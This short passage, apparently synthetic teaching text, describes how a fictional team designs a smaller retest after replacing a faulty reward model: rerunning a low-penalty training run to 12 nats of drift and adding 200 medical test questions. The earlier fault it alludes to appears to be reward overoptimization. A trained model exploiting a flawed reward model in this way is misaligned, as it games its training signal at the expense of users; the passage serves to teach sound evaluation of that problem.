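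A retest can be much smaller than the first trial. After replacing its reward model, the fictional team repeats the low-penalty run only until drift passes 12 nats, then scores the checkpoints at 6 and 12 nats. It adds 200 medical questions to the test prompts, because ten were enough to reveal the earlier fault but too few to show that the new reward model fixed it.
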